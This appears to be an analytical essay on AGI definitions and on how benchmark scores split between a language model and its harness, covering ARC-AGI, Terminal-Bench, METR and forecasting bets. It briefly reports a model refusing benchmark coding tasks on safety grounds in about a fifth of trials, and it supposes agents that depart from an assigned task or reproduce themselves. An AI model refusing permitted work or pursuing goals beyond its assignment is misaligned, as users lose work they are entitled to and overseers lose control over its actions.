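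Lakatos set out the idea in an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970). A research programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and some of these predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain away the latest problem. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and assumed there was another planet. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where they had calculated it would be, so the adjustment was progressive. In the same way, a critic who attributes Clerk's success to its code interpreter could predict which jobs Clerk will fail to learn without it.

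Longmire describes four stages in the meaning of AGI. Before 2020, he says, it meant human-level intelligence, with the Turing test as its benchmark. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced its levels of AGI, which he considers a reasonable adjustment. In 2024 people dismissed the old benchmarks as inadequate, and OpenAI redefined AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. By 2026, Chen and colleagues had announced that AGI had arrived. In Longmire's view, each change responded to some failure and required less of the machines.

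The order of events doesn't support Longmire's claim that AGI was redefined to accommodate failures. OpenAI's definition dates from 2018, before any of the failures he cites, and it requires autonomy, which many other definitions don't. He also counts ARC-AGI-2 among the changes made to protect the optimists' programme, but Chollet, a critic of language models, created the series it belongs to, and it made the test harder. Longmire reports that Amodei calls AGI a marketing term, but this distances Amodei from the word without giving it an easier meaning. A company's charter, a philosophers' article and an investor's slogan may not even belong to one research programme. If they do, Lakatos would have judged that programme by its predictions, and people can make good predictions while disagreeing about what "AGI" means.

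Longmire's main evidence about performance is also out of date. He writes that scores fell from 85% on ARC-AGI-1 to about 1% on ARC-AGI-2, and takes this as confirmation that imitation stops short of real generalisation. The 1% figure comes from the benchmark's early days in 2025, and later models have scored far higher. He had said that the optimists were most likely to recover if agents succeeded at truly novel tasks, and gave this a 20–25% chance of producing a real surprise within two years. By his own standard, the higher scores should count as some evidence for the optimists.

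His alternative theory distinguishes "derivation", which rearranges learned patterns, from "origination", which requires contact with the world. He says all current AI systems are limited to derivation. He lists five predictions that he considers confirmed, but several describe things that had already happened when he wrote. One is that definitions of AGI will keep getting easier to meet, and his evidence is the same history that suggested the prediction. Lakatos required a theory to predict new facts, and fitting the observations that inspired a theory does little to support it.

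Longmire's warning to the sceptics is more persuasive. He thinks they have the better record so far, but says their position also becomes unfalsifiable if they dismiss every new ability as not real intelligence and never specify what would count. He also complains that nobody can use "just pattern matching" to predict which tasks a system will fail at.

To his credit, he follows his own advice and describes what would change his mind, with probabilities. He gives a 10% chance that within five years "a derivation-only system" will pass a set of novelty tests while revising its internal model from new observations and producing more varied output as the tasks become less familiar. But he treats nearly the same abilities as the marks of origination, so if a language model showed all of them, he could conclude that it was no longer derivation-only and keep his theory. He could prevent this by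 replacing "derivation-only system" with a description that doesn't depend on the result, such as a transformer pretrained on text.

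## Which part of the system produces the result

An experiment can show which part of Clerk learned its thirty office jobs, but whether to call Clerk a language model after that depends on how we define the term. The experimenters put a weaker network in Clerk's harness, then put Clerk's network in a plainer harness. They also test the weaker network in the plainer harness, a combination that people tend to leave out. Without that score, they can't tell whether the two parts help independently or only together.

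The scores in this table are invented.

| Invented scores | Plain harness | Rich harness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 15% |
| Newer model | 30% | 70% |

Suppose a company replaces both parts at once and its score rises from 10% to 70%. An engineer who runs the newer model in both harnesses sees the score go from 30% to 70% and concludes that the harness did it. Her colleague runs both models in the rich harness, sees 15% become 70%, and concludes that the model did it. Both are right about what they measured. The newer model alone would have added 20 points and the rich harness alone 5. The remaining points are the interaction, the amount by which one part's effect depends on the other:

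$$(70-30)-(15-10)=35$$

These 35 points appear only when both the model and the harness are present. Splitting them equally would attribute 37.5 of the 60 points to the model and 22.5 to the harness. The equal split is a convention rather than a finding, and it would be unnecessary if the interaction were zero.

### GPT-4o and two thousand programs

Greenblatt's program search of June 2024 is a useful first case because ARC Prize also tested the model without it. GPT-4o wrote 2,048 Python programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), and an ordinary interpreter ran them on the example grids. GPT-4o then tried to debug the most promising failures. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system solved 43% of the 100 semi-private puzzles, which ARC Prize doesn't publish, and 42% of the 400 public ones.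 When asked directly for the answer, GPT-4o solved 5% of the semi-private puzzles and 9% of the public ones.

With the model fixed, then, the harness added 38 points on the semi-private set. A little probability shows how it could add so much. If each program has a chance $p$ of being right, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ programs is right is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that writes a correct program once in a thousand attempts will succeed 87% of the time if it gets 2,048 attempts, provided that something can recognise the correct program. Checking each program against the example grids does that fairly well. If the model succeeds only once in a million attempts, the same search raises its chance of success to just 0.2%. The search is most useful when the model can write the correct program but rarely does, and it can't find a program that the model never writes.

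Greenblatt also found that every doubling of the number of programs raised the score by about the same amount. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a method like his would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%, which works out at 2.7 points per doubling. They concluded that a score now applies only to a method run with a particular budget. A two-way table therefore needs to state the budget for "the harness".

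Competitors have also used brute-force search without a language model, trying combinations of operations that people had designed for this sort of puzzle. The best single entry of this kind scored 40% on a private set of puzzles, so replacing GPT-4o with such a search seems to lower the score very little. But GPT-4o wrote in a general-purpose language, without those specialized operations. The designers' knowledge therefore replaced some of the knowledge that the model supplied in Greenblatt's system.

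Jeremy Berman changed both the model and the search. After reading about Greenblatt's result, he built his own search around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as he describes in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*. Claude scored 14% alone and 53.6% with the search. It led GPT-4o by 9 points without a search and by about 11 points with one, so its advantage seems to depend very little on whether a search is used. However, Berman's search differed from Greenblatt's, and part of the 11-point lead may be due to a better search. Running Claude in Greenblatt's program, or GPT-4o in Berman's, would separate the effects of the model and the search, but the final 2024 leaderboard lists neither combination.

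### When the harness is mostly more model

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the coloured grids but leaves out puzzles that brute force could solve too easily. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that collects up to 29 candidate answers for each puzzle, 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. Some candidates come from a model that reads the grid as text, some from a model that sees a slightly distorted picture of it, and some from code. If the early candidates agree, the program stops there. Otherwise, three more runs of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each judge reads all the candidates with their reasoning and picks two answers, and the two answers with the most points become the system's guesses.

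ARC Prize measured this system at 72.9%, at a cost of $38.99 per puzzle. When it announced the result on 3 February 2026, the leaderboard listed GPT-5.2 on its own at 52.9% and $1.90 per puzzle. Land's program added 20 percentage points to its main model's score and cost about twenty times as much. He compares his result with the 54% of what he calls the best standalone models, but one of his two examples, Gemini 3 Pro, achieved its score with a refinement harness from the company Poetiq.

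Land's logs from the public puzzles show that most of the gain came from making many varied attempts. Of the 167 grids to complete, 144 had at least one correct candidate, and taking the two most common answers would have solved 120. The judges added seven more, including one for which 20 candidates were split between two wrong answers and only one candidate was right. They added another by assembling a correct answer from parts of wrong ones. The judges, the most original component, therefore account for eight of the 128 grids the system solved.

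The attempts and the judging are mostly runs of GPT-5.2, so crediting "the harness" with the 20 points means giving most of the credit to 23 additional runs of GPT-5.2 rather than to one. The ordinary code around them controls what each run is shown, counts the points and runs the candidate programs. Those programs mattered, but so did pictures and text. Of the 130 grids that received all 29 candidates, seven had a correct answer only from code, six only from pictures and two only from text.

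These counts show which candidates existed, but not what would happen if Land removed a method and ran the judges again. Land says he hasn't done that experiment, or one that removes each model in turn. A full run costs about $2,400, and each of his headline scores comes from a single run.

Within days, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 without Land's program. Land's leaderboard had listed a preview of Deep Think at 45.1%. Land expected better models to narrow the advantage of ensembles like his. But Google runs Deep Think on its own servers, where outsiders can't see how many chains of thought go into one answer, so it isn't a clean example of "the model alone" either. Someone would have to run Land's method with Deep Think to find out whether the method could still improve the results.

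### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In ARC-AGI-3, the grids become turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them, but when ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for a new OpenAI model on the semi-private games.

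The two harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. A game takes many turns, so the program has to call the model repeatedly. The Standard harness works with any company's model. It gives the model everything it needs to solve the game, but lets it keep only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter uses features a company has built for its own models. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning from earlier calls and uses compaction, which condenses a conversation that has grown too long. Neither setup is a bare network, since some program has to connect the model to the game.

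ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Effort matters a great deal without the Adapter and hardly at all with it, partly because scores with the Adapter are already close to the 100% limit. With a harder set of games, effort might matter more even with the Adapter. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000, unlike the gains from Greenblatt's and Land's methods. Astra improved without making more attempts, apparently because it no longer had to work out the same things again.

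The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Adapter beat Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. Both scores are Astra's, so they don't show what the harness can do with another model. OpenAI had tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a similar harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of retaining reasoning and turning on compaction for Sol, which had scored 7.8% on the Standard harness. If the tripling carried over to the same games, Sol would score about 23%.

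| | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 23%, an estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

On these figures, replacing Sol with Astra adds about 55 points in the Standard harness and 77 in the other. Switching from the Standard harness to the other adds about 16 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. The Next Web's headline is therefore half right. Astra wouldn't have reached 99.9% without the harness, but Sol had the same two features and scored far lower. The comparison that many outlets printed, 99.9% against 7.8%, changes both the model and the harness. The Next Web acknowledges that it had printed this comparison too.

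Much of the table is still empty. The models that scored below 1% in March have no published scores with an adapter, and Willison noted at Astra's launch that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had no published result on the benchmark. The "Provider Adapter" harness also differs by company, because it relies on whatever each company's service offers. Claude can't run in OpenAI's version, so scores in that column will compare each model together with its maker's software. Only the Standard column uses the same harness for every model. The best score in that column rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in under six months, which is strong evidence that the models improved.

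The dispute over whether this was AGI was more about what the test can show than about the model. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who said that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". He was referring to efficiency. In runs with the Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize is more guarded in its own report, where it writes "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its reasons are that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals, and that solving them was never meant as proof of AGI. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which Astra hasn't done.

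A person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking two moves ago. The Standard harness treats the model more like a player who forgets everything after each move except a note to herself. In that respect the Adapter is closer to the conditions under which people set the human baseline, though the human players had no scratch pad. ARC Prize's case for the Standard harness is strongest as a way to compare companies' models. Making it a requirement for AGI amounts to deciding that a system's working memory shouldn't depend on software its maker designed, which needs a separate argument. OpenAI's charter has no such requirement and defines AGI by economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of such work. Even a perfect score in these games would not by itself meet the charter's definition.

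In another experiment, ARC Prize used a harness called PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a path-finder, added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols, and wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. But Astra made the tools, much as the humans in Greenblatt's moon-landing analogy made their organisations. A weaker model would have made worse tools, so with PRO-LONG the choice of model partly determines what the harness contains.

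### Changing harnesses on coding and long tasks

Commercial coding agents offer a better test, because the same model can often run in several harnesses. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) checks whether METR had underrated models by testing them in its own simple harnesses instead of the ones their makers sell.

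In METR's ReAct harness, the model takes an action, reads the result and repeats. METR's other harness, Triframe, uses one copy of the model to give advice before each action, others to propose actions and still others to rate them. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a simple loop like ReAct with a better file editor. Claude Code is a loop that can start helper agents. Both products come with much longer instructions than METR's harnesses, and each company has tuned its product for its own models.

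The tuning made no detectable difference. To allow for chance, METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. The researcher also looked for ways the test might have been unfair to the products, but quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed the result. Some doubts remain because a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained for coding might have suited Codex better, and because both products are designed for a person to check in from time to time. The test had no user, but GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering to do more if the user wanted.

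Which harness works better may also depend on the model. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 seems to do better in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Triframe.

Terminal-Bench, which gives an agent tasks to complete by typing commands into a computer, covers more combinations of model and harness. Its team has run several models both in their makers' harnesses and in Terminus 2, the team's own neutral harness. These are scores on version 2.1, with error margins of 2 to 3 points.

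| Model | Maker's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code, 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code, 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code, 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI, 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI, 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini CLI, 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

For the three Claude models, Claude Code has a small and fairly steady advantage over Terminus 2. Going from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 adds 13.4 points in Claude Code and 14.3 in Terminus 2, so the gain from upgrading the model barely depends on the harness, and it is larger than the gain from switching harnesses.

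A model's score can depend heavily on its harness. In a comparison in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, GPT-5.4 scored 77.3% in OpenAI's harness, Codex CLI, and 54.8% in a neutral harness, Terminus 2. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 66.1% and 36.9%, so the small model in Codex CLI beat the large one in Terminus 2 by more than 11 points. One possible explanation is that the harnesses used different levels of reasoning effort. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* warns that some harnesses set or adjust reasoning effort in ways that an evaluator can't see or correct.

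A change in the test can also look like an effect of the harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 62.9% in Terminus 2. On version 2.1 it scored 70.1% and 63.8%, so Claude Code went from about 5 points behind to 6 points ahead. Between the two versions, the benchmark's team corrected 28 of the 89 tasks. Some depended on websites that had changed, and others didn't allow enough time or memory for a valid solution. In one, the instructions specified one database language and the tests required another.

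A score reported under one model's name can include another model's work. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) reports that in 20.9% of the trials behind Anthropic's score of 84.3% for Fable 5, the model refused on safety grounds and Claude Opus 4.8 took over. Scores also depend on the harness, so companies can choose the more flattering result. According to the same article, OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5, but the model scored 81% to 83% in the harness that Anthropic used for its own models, which narrows or reverses its lead.

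### Testing Marcus's claim about Claude Code

Marcus credited Claude Code's success to its symbolic parts and not to scaling. The leaked source code couldn't show whether he was right, but these experiments can help. If the symbolic program were the main source of that success, replacing the program should hurt performance a lot, and replacing the model should preserve most of the benefit.

Benchmark results suggest that the model matters more than the symbolic code around it. Claude models score about 3 to 7 points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1 outside Claude Code, and show no clear difference on METR's tasks. Keeping Claude Code but replacing Fable 5 with GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, lowers the Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 83.1% to 58.7%. On the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, four models ran in Claude Code with the same loop, permission rules and IF-THEN statements, and their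 scores ranged from 5.1% for GLM 5.2 to 33.8% for Fable 5. Terminal-Bench 2.0 was the current version when Marcus wrote, and on it Opus 4.6 scored lower in Claude Code, whose symbolic code he praised, than in the neutral harness.

Marcus can reply that Terminus 2 and ReAct also let the model run commands on an ordinary computer, so by his broad definition they are neurosymbolic too, and the comparison only shows that one neurosymbolic system does about as well as another. This is a good reply, but it gives up the claim that the leaked kernel is what makes Claude Code special. It also doesn't show that the symbols deserve more credit than the network. A language model that can't run commands would score zero on Terminal-Bench, because every task requires them, and so would a terminal with no model to type into it. The score depends on having both, so it can't be divided between them. We can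 still measure how much the score changes when each part is swapped for another existing version, and for Claude Code the choice of network has mattered several times as much as the choice of software around it.

The other half of his claim, that scaling isn't the reason, is easier to defend. A newer Claude differs from an older one in more than size. Anthropic may have trained it on different data, with more reinforcement learning, or in something like Claude Code itself. So if changing the model has a large effect, scaling isn't necessarily the cause. Outsiders can't test whether it is, because they would need several versions of the network that differ only in how much computation was used to train them.

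Marcus could also argue that symbolic AI contributes during training, since by his standards the programs that check answers during reinforcement learning are symbolic. Their influence would appear in the table as a better model. He could also cite Astra's notes in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize describes a shorthand, almost like code, that Astra invented for each game to track objects and plan moves, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". The Standard harness contains no symbolic planner, so the language model itself learned to do what looks like the symbol manipulation Marcus has always asked for.

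### Extensions that move into the weights

People first added several of the abilities in these tables from outside the model. In 2022, users asked for a chain of thought with a few sentences in the prompt. Two years later, OpenAI trained o1 to write one unprompted, which moved the ability from the prompt into the weights. ARC Prize described o1 as applying the "let's think step by step" idea in training as well as in use.

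By late 2025, putting the instruction back in the prompt could make results worse. Land tried telling his models to identify the pattern, describe the rule, and then apply it. He also suggested things to look for, such as symmetry. The more he prescribed, the worse the models did on the hardest puzzles. He thinks that following his instructions took effort away from solving the puzzle, and that the models all ended up with similar answers. He bases this on his experience during development, not on a controlled experiment, but we would expect the same result if the models had already learned better methods than the ones he recommended.

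Tool use followed the same pattern. Land recounts that in 2023 a system called Toolformer showed that a model could learn from training when and how to call outside programs. The calculator or search engine stays outside the model, but the judgement about when to use it moves into the weights. Earlier harnesses had to supply that judgement through detailed instructions.

In 2024 the best systems that predicted ARC's answer grids directly all used test-time training, which fine-tunes the network on each puzzle's examples before it answers. Chollet and colleagues expected this to become the main way for language models to handle unfamiliar tasks, and to become popular in products from 2026. Then o3 did better on ARC-AGI-1 with long chains of thought, and GPT-5.2 reached 52.9% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 with no known fine-tuning for individual puzzles. According to Land, ARC Prize also switches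 off tool calls when it tests OpenAI models, so GPT-5.2 had no interpreter to run programs in. Different training apparently let GPT-5.2 reach this score without adapting its weights to each puzzle or searching through thousands of programs, both of which had seemed necessary.

A network trained inside its company's own harness learns to rely on that harness, which undermines the experiment's assumption that the rows and columns are separate. Removing Astra's earlier reasoning may take away something it learned to rely on in training, in which case the Standard score partly measures how well Astra works without it. Similarly, GPT-5's offers to a user who wasn't there look like habits from a product in which a person reads the replies.

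If a network absorbs what a harness used to provide, the harness should matter less for newer models, and there is some evidence that it does. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Codex CLI added 22.5 points to GPT-5.4's score and 5.2 points to GPT-5.5's. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% in Codex CLI, according to Snorkel AI, and 87.3% in Terminus 2, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). But the two Astra scores come from different testers, and scores near the top have less room to differ. The decline also wasn't steady, since the older GPT-5.3-Codex gained only 10.6 points. On ARC-AGI-3, the harness still added at least 36 points to Astra's score, possibly because models learned good coding habits before they learned to keep good notes.

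The boundary between "the language model" and "what people added to it" therefore holds only for a particular model at a particular time. The claim that language models need an outside search to solve ARC puzzles was a fair summary of GPT-4o in June 2024 but is false of GPT-5.2. Sceptics who meant the network alone have to accept GPT-5.2's result as a counterexample, because nothing outside the network did the searching. Proponents can't credit the result to text prediction alone, because it took a different kind of training, in which programs checked the answers.

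Some of the system's work can't be moved into the network. A network can learn to predict whether a program will pass its tests, but something outside the network still has to run them to find out. It can also learn to take excellent notes, but what a customer said yesterday wasn't in its training data. The system has to store that information either in a file, which the harness must keep, or by changing the weights after release, which is the kind of learning Byrnes says a frozen network can't do.

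## Forecasts and bets that say which system counts

Abilities keep moving from the harness into the network, so anyone who forecasts AGI has to decide which systems will count before knowing how developers will build them. People who run forecasting sites or bet money have had to write down their criteria. Most judge a system by its results and only loosely restrict how it is built. Their forecasts and bets can therefore settle whether a capable AI has arrived, but rarely whether it is an extended language model.

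### What Metaculus means by "unified"

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and earn points for accuracy. It first published its question about "weakly general AI" as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. To qualify, one system must do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
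- score at least 90% on a test of working out what the pronouns in tricky sentences refer to
- do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

A harder Metaculus question is when the "first general AI system" will be devised. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, assemble a model Ferrari, answer questions in many academic fields and solve 90% of a set of programming problems. Manifold, a site where people trade forecasts for play money, has a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, with older criteria that required at least 75% in every academic field and an average of 90%. By February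 2026, when Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* saved the page, only the average remained, so forecasts from different years are about slightly different systems. In late July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions gave median dates of August 2028 for the weaker system and October 2032 for the stronger one.

Both questions require a "single unified software system". The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress during a game. Metaculus adds that it should "not simply be cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks" like those in the test.

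A language model with a calculator easily meets this requirement. The calculator is specialised, but one network reads the exam, selects the calculations and can explain the answer. It is less clear whether the model may use the calculator, because the criteria don't mention calculators and from 2016 the SAT had a section in which students couldn't use one. The terms in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* are more precise, allowing "a model/ensemble of models" but ruling out a calculator on the mathematics test.

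A coding agent should usually count as unified too, since the same network and loop handle every task. Montezuma's Revenge is harder to judge because the agent might write a program that recognises ladders and plans a route, much as Astra wrote a path-finder for ARC Prize's maze. If the agent writes it during its 100 hours of play, the system has learned it, but if engineers install the same program beforehand, they have added a sub-system specialised for one of the tests. Who makes a part and when seems to be what matters, but the criteria don't mention either.

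The programming test in the harder question raises a similar problem. Only the system's first answer counts, which stops developers from generating many answers and submitting the best. But a coding agent could write fifty programs, run them all on the examples and submit one, so its first answer would already be a choice from fifty.

Some groups of models would fail the requirement for a unified system. In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that only the Atari game was left of the four weaker criteria. He said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the pronoun test and GPT-4 the SAT. A program that sent each test to the right one of these models would be close to what Metaculus wants to exclude, although a newer model could probably do all three by itself. Land's group of models for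 ARC-AGI-2 is more plausibly unified, because its members are general models that attempt the same puzzles and judge one another's answers. A system in which a language model describes the progress of a separate game-playing program is harder to classify. It can report its progress, as Metaculus asks, but its parts are still specialists.

A single network isn't necessarily general either. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that developers could fine-tune one model on exactly these tests. That model would have no separate sub-systems, but it might be worse at everything else.

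If people disagree about a system, the question's author and two AI experts he has chosen take a majority vote. They might have to reject a very capable system on a technicality, because today's models have probably been trained on more than ten SAT exams and outsiders can't check. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* records a rude word that prediction market users have for someone who loses a prescient bet on a technicality. Forecasters pay attention to such details. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system.

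### Marcus against Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
2. do the same for a new novel
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
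4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language
7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
10. convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

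If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he is at least about 91% sure of winning. In January 2025, forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. The bet remains open, and the judges may take months after the deadline to decide.

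A system that did the first six tasks perfectly would still need to do two of the last four. If one of those was converting proofs, it would still need a prizewinning book, screenplay or discovery. Few people could do any of these, so Brundage might lose even if AI had matched most educated adults on everything else in the list.

The terms don't restrict the architecture, so a bare language model would be eligible, as would a coding agent, a neurosymbolic hybrid or a system built to LeCun's design. The tasks "should not be performed by 10 completely separate systems", but developers may adapt a system to each task at a modest cost. Marcus and Brundage suggest about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. They left out physical tasks such as cooking so that the result wouldn't depend on progress in hardware.

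The bet is therefore a useful test of progress in AI, but it does little to settle the dispute about language models. If Brundage wins because of a language model with a code interpreter, Marcus can pay and still call the system neurosymbolic, as he already does with Claude Code. If Marcus wins because no machine has written a great novel, that won't show that a system with a different core would have done better.

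### Alexander against Vitor

Scott Alexander made a bet to test a claim about architecture. In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when the user wanted it on the fox. A reader called Vitor thought that fixing this required an internal model of the world and might be as hard as building general intelligence. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander predicted that a successor "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" would solve these problems.

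His evidence came from nine text prompts that Marcus had used to expose GPT-2's failures. He gave them to a recent version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. But OpenAI had by then also begun training its models to follow instructions, so size wasn't the only difference. Alexander acknowledged that Marcus might still be right that GPT models lacked something essential, and argued only that these failures didn't show it.

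They bet $100 on how accurately the best image generator available on 1 June 2025 would follow prompts. Alexander would choose the generator, which would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts, such as a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. He would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one picture was correct in every detail. If they disagreed about the result, the writer Gwern would decide.

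According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Scott Alexander declared victory in his bet on image models after three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers protested, and evaluators at the data-labelling company Surge AI passed only one of the three prompts he claimed. Forecasters in Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Surge's Edwin Chen during 2023, but in January 2024 Surge passed DALL-E 3 on only two prompts. Small details mattered, and Chen's *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* reported that most of the basketballs looked more orange than red. In June 2025, GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly at the first attempt. Gwern ruled that Alexander had won, accepting one ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow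 tint.

The bet's terms allowed any image generator, so the result doesn't show that scale fixed the errors. DALL-E 2 turned random noise into a picture step by step, while OpenAI built GPT-4o's image generator into the language model itself. Vitor was wrong about how long the problem would last, but he could still argue that solving it took more than a bigger version of the old system.

The terms were also generous. Suppose a model draws each scene correctly only one time in five. The chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is

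$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 89\%$$

and the chance of passing at least three of the five prompts is about 99%. A model that was usually wrong could therefore be almost certain to win the bet. GPT-4o did better than it needed to, but five scenes that people had discussed in public for three years are still a small test.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet on its terms but denied that AI had "mastered" combining parts into wholes. He asked GPT-4o to draw five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. He argued that only new prompts were a fair test, because developers might have trained the model on the famous ones. Alexander had also reported a complicated scene that GPT-4o couldn't get right. Marcus predicted that people would still easily find such failures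 at the end of 2027 because of "limitations inherent in LLMs".

### The sceptic's predictions of 2024

In the 2024 exchange about Greenblatt's program search, under *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast*, JWS listed several things that "primarily-LLM" systems were unlikely to do. JWS didn't count CICERO as a language model, and expected these systems to be even more likely to fail with minimal scaffolding. JWS said minimal scaffolding would exclude, for example, code that recognises a Turing test and sends it to a special module. This exclusion is close to Metaculus's rule, but it doesn't specify how much surrounding code a "primarily-LLM" system may have.

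The first prediction was that such systems wouldn't consistently win an imitation game against an interrogator who knows the opponent is built on a language model and knows its weaknesses. Judges usually mistook GPT-4.5 for a human, but they weren't specialists in the failures of language models. The prediction hasn't been refuted so far, mainly because nobody has published a result under these conditions. JWS also kept the best questions secret to keep them out of future models' training data, and set no date beyond "the near future".

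JWS also thought the systems highly unlikely to maintain and reproduce themselves, or to "develop agentic designs independently" without a person prompting or directing them. Astra wrote its own tools in ARC Prize's maze game, which is some evidence against a broad reading of that prediction but not a narrow one, because people had told Astra to play. If an agent starts on an assigned task and then pursues something else, JWS could say that a person had directed it, and a critic could say that nobody had directed the part that mattered. Nobody can settle whether the prediction failed in such a case without first specifying how much instruction counts as direction.

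The third prediction was that such models wouldn't bring an exponential increase in the rate of research. It doesn't specify a measure, and even growth of 1% a year is exponential. JWS also expected the models to help scientists frame problems, while novel problems stayed difficult. This part looks weaker now. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that AI agents had recently settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, with the results confirmed by formal proof checkers. Several AI systems also got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. However, some readers doubted that the agents could explain their work well enough to write the papers themselves. Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI because researchers don't have to wait for laboratory experiments.

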